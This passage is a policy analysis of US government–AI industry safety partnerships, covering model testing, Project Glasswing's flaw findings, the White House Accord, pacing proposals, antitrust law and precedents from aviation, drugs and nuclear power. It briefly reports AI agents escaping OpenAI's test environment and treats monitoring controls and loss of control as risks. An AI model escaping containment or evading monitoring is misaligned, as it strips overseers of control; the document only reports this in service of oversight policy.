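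Testers also need enough time to find problems. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. But long tests can delay useful products. According to Hindustan Times, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. Giving testers early and continuous access can ease this conflict, although companies then have to support them while a model is still changing.

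Testers can cause delays. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August and could resume most evaluation work by October 1. A company that had to pass those tests before a release could have waited weeks for reasons unrelated to its model.

This premise fails if testers have only days to examine a model, or if they keep reporting serious problems after the company has set a release date. Outsiders could check by comparing when testers first received the model, when they reported each problem, and when the company fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic published only some of those dates.

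### Project Glasswing's unfixed flaws

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, tests a different form of sharing, in which defenders get early access. It gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic later offered its scanning tools to other qualified security teams.

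In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in an earlier version. Security firms checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws in open-source software and confirmed about 91% of them.

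Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in this software, and Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tracked its progress. The table combines Garrity's count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with the later count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

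| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In those two months, the number of reported flaws waiting for a fix rose by 2,770, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. By November, about 4% of the valid flaws Anthropic had reported were marked fixed.

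These figures understate the project's results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone outnumber all the fixes marked in the ledger. Anthropic also went months without updating the ledger before September, so some repairs may be missing.

Even so, the gap shows that Mythos greatly reduced the work of finding flaws without equally reducing the work of fixing them. People have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break something else. Open-source maintainers, the people who look after the software, are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It began sending unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them, which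 moved some of the checking to the maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the project's reports. He found that 19 did not describe a security flaw and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

Early access therefore helped most where the recipient had paid engineers ready to make repairs. For other software, funding maintainers might improve security more than sending them another thousand reports. Project Glasswing also provides little evidence about what governments contribute, since it began as a company program and in May Anthropic was still planning to bring in the US and allied governments.

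### Sharing the cost of security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes partnerships between governments and frontier developers because stronger protection for model weights is expensive and much of the benefit goes to the country, so companies have too little reason to pay for it. The paper estimates that a developer could reach the third of RAND's five security levels in about a year and the fourth in two to three years with private money. The fifth, which is meant to stop the best-funded foreign governments, would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies.

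Under one proposal, companies would use secure computing sites run with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear secrets. Government hackers could also attack a company's defences and explain how to improve them. The government could share the cost by paying for facilities, offering tax relief, or promising to buy from companies that reach a certain security level.

Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on interviews and a workshop with 14 participants. Security partnerships ranked sixth for importance but were not among the ten most cost-effective ideas. Cost-effectiveness here means importance relative to the effort required and how much others are already doing, so a difficult project can rank low even if it is worth completing. Some simpler forms of cooperation were among the ten, including incident response plans, which ranked third, and sharing information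 about threats and incidents, which ranked sixth.

The ranking suggests a government should start by exchanging information and planning for emergencies, but it reflects only the opinion of a small group. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and Irregular staff helped design the study. The paper discloses that several recommendations, including the partnerships, could increase demand for the company's services. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with this conflict in mind.

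A five-year plan also has to protect models that do not exist yet. If companies build dangerous models before the plan is complete, a partnership that aims only for the highest level will leave those models exposed in the meantime.

### The case that testing serves AI leadership

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that testing can help a country lead in AI, because businesses and the military will be slow to use the most powerful models until they trust them to work reliably. Better tests, and research into how models work, would give them that confidence. The country that understands its models best could then use them more widely.

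Frazier and Rozenshtein think the United States spends too little on this research. They favor more funding for CAISI and the National AI Research Resource. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data, and it supported more than 600 projects during a two-year pilot. Private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the resource. The public program is small by comparison, but most private investment pays for things other than safety research, so the ratio can't measure the shortfall in safety research.

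Companies may also avoid sharing information because they fear breaking competition law. They can legally discuss safety standards through the Frontier Model Forum, but discussing future products and release dates is riskier. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose using this power to help companies share ways to reduce cyber and biological risks. They also propose that the government survey frontier companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally.

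The weakest step in their argument is the claim that understanding leads to leadership. They do not measure how much more a business or army would use AI after better testing. Customers may hold back for other reasons, such as price or the difficulty of reorganising their work. Testing could also slow adoption by revealing that a model is unreliable, though avoiding a bad product may still be the right decision.

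### Shared data in aviation

Aviation has a much longer record of this kind of cooperation. After several fatal crashes in the mid-1990s, the US government and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions. They study accidents together, agree on the main causes, and choose the changes most likely to save lives.

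Later, airlines also began to pool data from ordinary flights and pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Analysts remove identifying details, and the FAA generally promises not to use the information to punish people who report honest errors. An airline can therefore learn about a danger from other airlines' near misses before it has a crash of its own.

The team aimed to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But airlines were also buying safer aircraft and installing better systems to warn pilots of high ground, some of which the FAA required. If those changes alone would have halved the risk, the team would account for 33 of the 83 percentage points. Nobody knows the team's actual share, because there was no similar group of American airlines outside the arrangement to compare.

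Pooled data prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when planes and helicopters had come close together near the airport. The records showed the danger, but nobody had removed it. Many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing likewise remain unfixed.

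Sharing safety lessons is harder in frontier AI than in aviation. Airlines fly similar aircraft millions of times a year, so dangerous patterns show up in the data, and a fix for one airline usually works for another. AI models change every few months and can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Rivals might also learn from a near-miss report what a company's unreleased model can do. Even so, AI companies could adopt a system of protected near-miss reports like the airlines', which would help most with problems that several companies share.

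### Paying for faster drug reviews

Drug companies have paid part of the cost of government safety reviews since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

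Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews produced benefits worth $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They also counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their most pessimistic figure was 56,000, which still left a net gain of 84,000 years under the lowest estimate of the benefit.

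In the same year, Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive the FDA's strongest warning label.

The evidence on withdrawals is weak because few drugs were involved. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA officials disputed some of the data. Drugs that are hard to judge may take longer to review and be riskier to begin with, so the deadline may not have caused the whole difference.

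Both findings can be true. More reviewers can help patients overall by speeding up most decisions, while a deadline leads to a few rushed ones. For AI, this suggests paying for more testers before promising faster tests. A deadline is safer if testers can extend it when they find something serious. Fees from AI companies could pay for those testers, but could also make them depend on the companies whose models they examine.

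The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so companies could not use the faster process to avoid a review. CAISI cannot block a model's release, so a company that found its testing too slow could release the model without waiting, unless another part of the government stepped in.

### What would have happened without the partnerships

The government tests of AI models found flaws, which the companies then fixed. But to show that the partnerships made AI safer, researchers would need to know how many of those flaws the companies would have found and fixed anyway. To show that the partnerships made safety cheaper, they would also need to know how much time and money the same improvement would have taken without government help.

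No one has made either comparison. The companies with agreements are the leading developers, which also have large safety teams and the most capable models, so other companies make a poor comparison group. Comparing models before and after testing wouldn't isolate the effect of testing either, because companies keep improving their safeguards for other reasons. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain requests. The institute's tests may have contributed to that kind of progress, but so may the companies' own research. The main accounts of the results also come from the companies and agencies that took part, which have a reason to describe the work as a success.

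A better study could choose at random which of a company's new safeguards the government would test first. A separate team would then attack all of them and compare how many flaws remained. The company would have to delay some useful tests briefly, but it could repair everything before release.

A cheaper method is to have two teams test the same system without sharing their results. Suppose the company's team finds 20 flaws and the government's team finds 12, of which eight are the same. The government's team has then added four new flaws and duplicated eight. Biologists use similar figures to estimate the size of animal populations:

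estimated total = 20 × 12 / 8 = 30

The teams have found 24 different flaws between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The company could then compare the cost of the government's test, which found four flaws the company had missed, with the cost of finding four more by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish these numbers in their 2025 accounts.

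## The claim that partnerships can hold competitors to a common standard

Finding a flaw early helps less if stopping to fix it would leave a company behind its rivals. Supporters of partnerships argue that if each company would be more careful as long as the others were too, the government can bring them together to agree on one standard. Caution then stops being a disadvantage, because every competitor has to meet the same standard. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, yet the industry's proposals depend on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

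The argument assumes that the standard binds every company that matters, that somebody detects breaches, and that a company that breaches the standard loses more than it gains. It also assumes that the standard covers whatever drives the risk, which could be weak controls, speed or both.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, also signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The accord therefore leaves out Microsoft, a frontier developer that already lets CAISI test its models.

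The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the short text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
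2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord contains no penalties and no provisions on how fast companies may develop AI. In it, the companies acknowledge that lawmakers might later turn the four steps into law, but promise to take them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies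 could therefore pass their audits after tests of very different difficulty.

The words "during training" matter because a standard that applied only to released products would have missed most of the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of those agents were running an internal research model.

A few days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released so far gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according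 to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
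| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all its deadlines before an outsider had assessed any of its controls. Even the board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. At least one signatory, Anthropic, has gone further than hiring an auditor for a single review. It has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, though paying its own evaluator creates an obvious conflict of interest.

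### Controls and speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still decides how much computing power to put into capability research and gains as much as before by being early. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change this, because the law would leave speed to each company. Gan accepts that audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, although the companies in the model then race somewhat faster. The model doesn't measure how well audits or board committees work.

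The reply is that the accord was meant to improve controls, not to set the pace of development. Zuckerberg said it should give people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended". Trump has openly rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The break-ins of 2026 were also failures of control, and better monitoring might have prevented them without slowing development.

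That fairly describes the accord's purpose, but controls also slow development somewhat. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, uses about a sixth of the computing power for some of its research. In Gan's model, a cut of that size in all capability research would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about one month. A company that accepted this slowdown while its competitors did not would see its chance of winning the commercial prize fall from 33% to about 32%, compared with 17% if it alone waited a year.

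The difference affects whether companies keep voluntary agreements. A company might well keep a promise that lowers its chances by one or two percentage points, since it also wants to avoid the next break-in, but it has much less reason to keep one that halves them. So even if the accord succeeds on its own terms, that would be weak evidence that a partnership can hold competitors to a standard that seriously hurts them.

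### Designs with more force

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposes that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary. To encourage developers to join, the proposal would protect them from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The government could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations.

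Ball's plan binds only the companies that opt in, and those that leave lose their protection from lawsuits. For example, a developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year would join if the standards cost $30 million to meet, but not if they cost $80 million. The certifying bodies might then compete for customers by keeping their standards cheap to meet, so the plan depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licenses. The protection is also poorly suited to catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage anyway.

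Amodei's proposal doesn't depend on companies volunteering. In his June essay, Amodei calls for qualified third parties to test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if tests showed an unacceptable risk. A government agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorize and inspect private testers. To limit abuse, the power to block would apply only to the four risks and come with safeguards against political favoritism.

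This would bind unwilling companies too, and a company that failed or refused the tests could lose the revenue from a whole generation of models. But a power over releases comes too late if a model does harm inside the company. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) partly addresses this problem by calling for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The first step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could examine models during training and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, and Amodei expects it to be much harder.

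Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. That fits the pattern in Gan's model, since admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down alone. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), sets out principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei treats the essay's five main elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

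In a blueprint sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on national security risks. In return, federal law would protect them from state rules on the security of frontier models. The partnership would bind only the companies that joined, and any that left would lose this protection. How strongly that would discourage them from leaving depends on the state laws they would face. California's fines are so small that protection from its current law is worth little to a frontier developer. Protection would be worth more if states began to require outside audits, a requirement OpenAI has lobbied against.

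Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has called for an agreed framework for pacing. This proposal addresses speed more directly than the other designs, but it would have to define what it paces. Musk supported Amodei's call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A limit on releases alone would not have affected OpenAI's internal research model. A limit on training compute would affect such a model earlier, but companies could partly offset it with more efficient methods.

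| Design | Whom it binds | What defection costs | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Reputation | No |
| Ball's certifying bodies | Developers that opt in | Protection from misuse lawsuits | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 blueprint | Developers that opt in | Protection from state rules | No |
| Amodei's testing law | Every developer above the threshold | The right to release the model | Only when a model fails |
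| Agreed pacing framework | Those that agree, unless a law extends it | Whatever the agreement or law provides | Yes |

Penalties also depend on detection. A company has a financial reason to comply only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a company would gain $300 million by secretly skipping a control and releasing a model six weeks early. If it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $1.5 billion to deter it. If evaluators inside the company raise that chance to four in five, a penalty above $375 million is enough. The largest fines in the California and New York laws are far below either figure, but a blocked release could cost a leading developer more than either. Evaluators with employee-like access therefore strengthen any of these designs, including the voluntary ones, if they can report their findings to someone outside the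 company.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts generally treat a bare agreement to produce less as illegal, whatever the motive. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that enforcers could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Private parties can also sue for three times their losses.

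The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. That covers a good deal of safety work. But according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies' statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates.

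A common standard can also be illegal because it makes products worse. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies can reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum that anyone may exceed. That works for safeguards but not for pacing agreements, which have to set a maximum for capability.

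Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. In the same article, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. In his view they are lawful under the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

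Officials have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of Clayton's task force, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. These objections have merit because an agreement that slows every company would also protect today's leading companies from competition with one another.

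Companies that want to cooperate still have little official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked the public for ideas in early 2026 but had issued no replacement by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

One remedy is a business review, in which companies describe a specific plan and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, has offered to meet with any frontier company that has a concern. A favorable answer would reassure the companies about the current government but wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives somewhat more protection. For qualifying joint research and standard-setting, it requires courts to weigh benefits against harms and can limit damages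 to actual losses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both new legislation and guidance from regulators.

Encouragement from the White House would not exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and held that the approval of government employees gave them no immunity. The accord avoids most of this danger because it has no terms on speed, though even regular meetings to set standards could raise concerns. The simplest way to avoid the legal risk of a pacing rule is for Congress to set the limit itself. Companies that separately obey a law are not conspiring with each other, and the law also binds those that would have refused to sign an agreement.

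### How nuclear operators police each other

Nuclear power offers the best precedent for a common standard among companies. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the industry to police its own standards. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

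INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's results at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also be expensive, since the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, has tied premiums to the grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut a plant down.

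In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how much INPO depended on that last power. For years INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The closure showed the company's directors the consequences of ignoring INPO, and when INPO then put pressure on them, the top executives soon left.

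The industry's record improved. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, so in this case safety and productivity rose together. But the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to run their plants well. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no similar group of non-members for comparison.

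Peer inspection can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner layer to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage in time. A valve had stuck open at the same plant in 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Frontier AI lacks most of what made INPO effective. In INPO's early years, electric utilities were mostly local monopolies, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one and had little reason to hide what it had learned. Federal law also made every operator help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeded private insurance. An AI company owes nothing when a rival's model causes harm, and may pick up the rival's customers. Reactors change slowly, so an inspector can learn what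 a good plant looks like, while a new model may fail in a way nobody has seen. No American agency has a general power to stop a frontier model, although the government forced Fable 5 offline. AI's one clear advantage is that there are far fewer companies to watch.

The chemical industry shows what can happen without such backing. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or serious penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable nonmembers. The accord is stronger because it requires outside auditors, but it has nothing like the nuclear insurer or regulator.

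### Companies outside the arrangement

None of the accord's signatories is Chinese, and American law can reach a foreign developer only where the United States has some leverage. The United States could keep untested foreign models off its market, much as the EU's rules cover any company that sells there. It could also restrict exports of advanced chips. Neither measure can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

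Open-weight models are also a problem inside the accord. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published such models, can monitor them during training but not after people download them, so the promise to monitor models during deployment means little for open weights. Companies outside the accord sometimes take precautions, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no common standard required it to.

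How much a developer outside the partnership matters depends on the kind of harm. An attacker needs only one capable model, so safeguards on the leading models protect people only until a model without them catches up. At hacking, Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, which is enough time for defenders to repair some important software but not much more. For loss of control over the most advanced AI, it matters more how long the partnership's members can slow down before an outsider takes the lead.

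Suppose the outsider is G months behind and slows by a fraction f of whatever the members do, because it learns from their models and published methods. The members keep their lead as long as their own delay is shorter than:

G / (1 − f)

If the members are six months ahead of an outsider that doesn't slow at all, they can delay by up to six months before it catches up. If half of their slowdown carries over to the outsider, they can delay by up to 12 months. The AI Security Institute's hacking results suggest a gap of four to seven months, though it could be larger in other abilities. Nobody has measured how much of a slowdown carries over.

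A gap this size would not undo the accord, since controls like OpenAI's delay a company by only about a month in Gan's model, but it could undo a longer slowdown. When every company in the model finishes about four months late, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. A common rule that allows 12 months of delay lowers it to 47%. If an independent outsider were only four months behind, the members would have to give up most of that reduction in risk or let the outsider pass them, and the outsider would add dangers that these figures don't include.

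A wider agreement would raise the limit, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is close to one. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

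## Whether the government partner can stay independent

Shared testing and common standards need a government that judges safety fairly. Officials may fail to do so because they are too close to the companies, want the models for their own purposes, or make decisions that nobody can check or challenge.

### How to recognise regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The idea became famous in 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Many people now use the term for any friendly contact between officials and companies, so accusations of capture are easy to make but hard to test.

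Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, then show that the overseer repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favor and that the industry deliberately caused this. OpenAI's weekly meetings with British testers don't satisfy that standard, because the testers remained free to report what they found. Stronger evidence would be managers overruling their technical staff after a company complains, or findings becoming milder between drafts without new facts.

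People who move between government and industry increase the risk of capture. Several former Biden officials work for Anthropic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*. The company has also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the proposal for a partnership on AI defence. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company, but these hires alone don't show that any decision changed.

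The June 2026 executive order on government access to models is a harder case. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he thought the order might be too burdensome. For several days, observers believed that lobbying by the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had stopped the order, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

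This is good evidence that the industry tried to weaken the order, but nobody has shown that testers need more than 30 days. If testers kept running out of time and officials still refused to extend the period, the case for capture would be much stronger.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an overseer relies too heavily on the company it oversees. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

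The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA left 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

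Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

| Question | Who dealt with it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How far could MCAS move the tail? | Boeing, after the FAA had seen an earlier design | Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers didn't know |
| What would happen if a sensor failed? | Boeing | MCAS relied on one sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds |
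| What did pilots need to know? | An FAA group, using information from Boeing | The group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |

Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, according to a 2020 US House committee report. The company also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing checkers who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

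Some of this was deception, which can fool an honest overseer too. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Other findings fit the definition of capture better. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Congress had also passed a law weeks before the first crash that encouraged the FAA to delegate more work.

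Congress changed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who check designs on its behalf, and forbids their managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical changes. The FAA must also examine a critical new feature, including the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond, before delegating decisions about it. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had made interference harder but that managers could still retaliate against the employees who check designs.

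Weak oversight didn't save Boeing time in the end. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company roughly $20 billion.

AI testers can easily repeat the mistake with MCAS, because companies often change a model after outsiders have examined it. More training or access to new tools could make the earlier results worthless. A testing agreement should therefore require the company to report important changes and give the testers time to examine the version customers will receive.

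### Rules that burden cheaper rivals

An industry can also shape the rules in its own favor. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary on the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5, warns that government vetting could allow only a few models to reach the market. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the June order strengthens intelligence agencies and "a handful of powerful companies".

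Large companies can gain from a rule that costs everyone the same amount. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a rival with $200 million spends 10%. If the rival competes mainly on price, the audit may take away its advantage. Voluntary contributions can also favour large companies. After the government withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic offered dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Few small developers could match that offer, and officials who come to depend on such help may find it harder to criticise the company.

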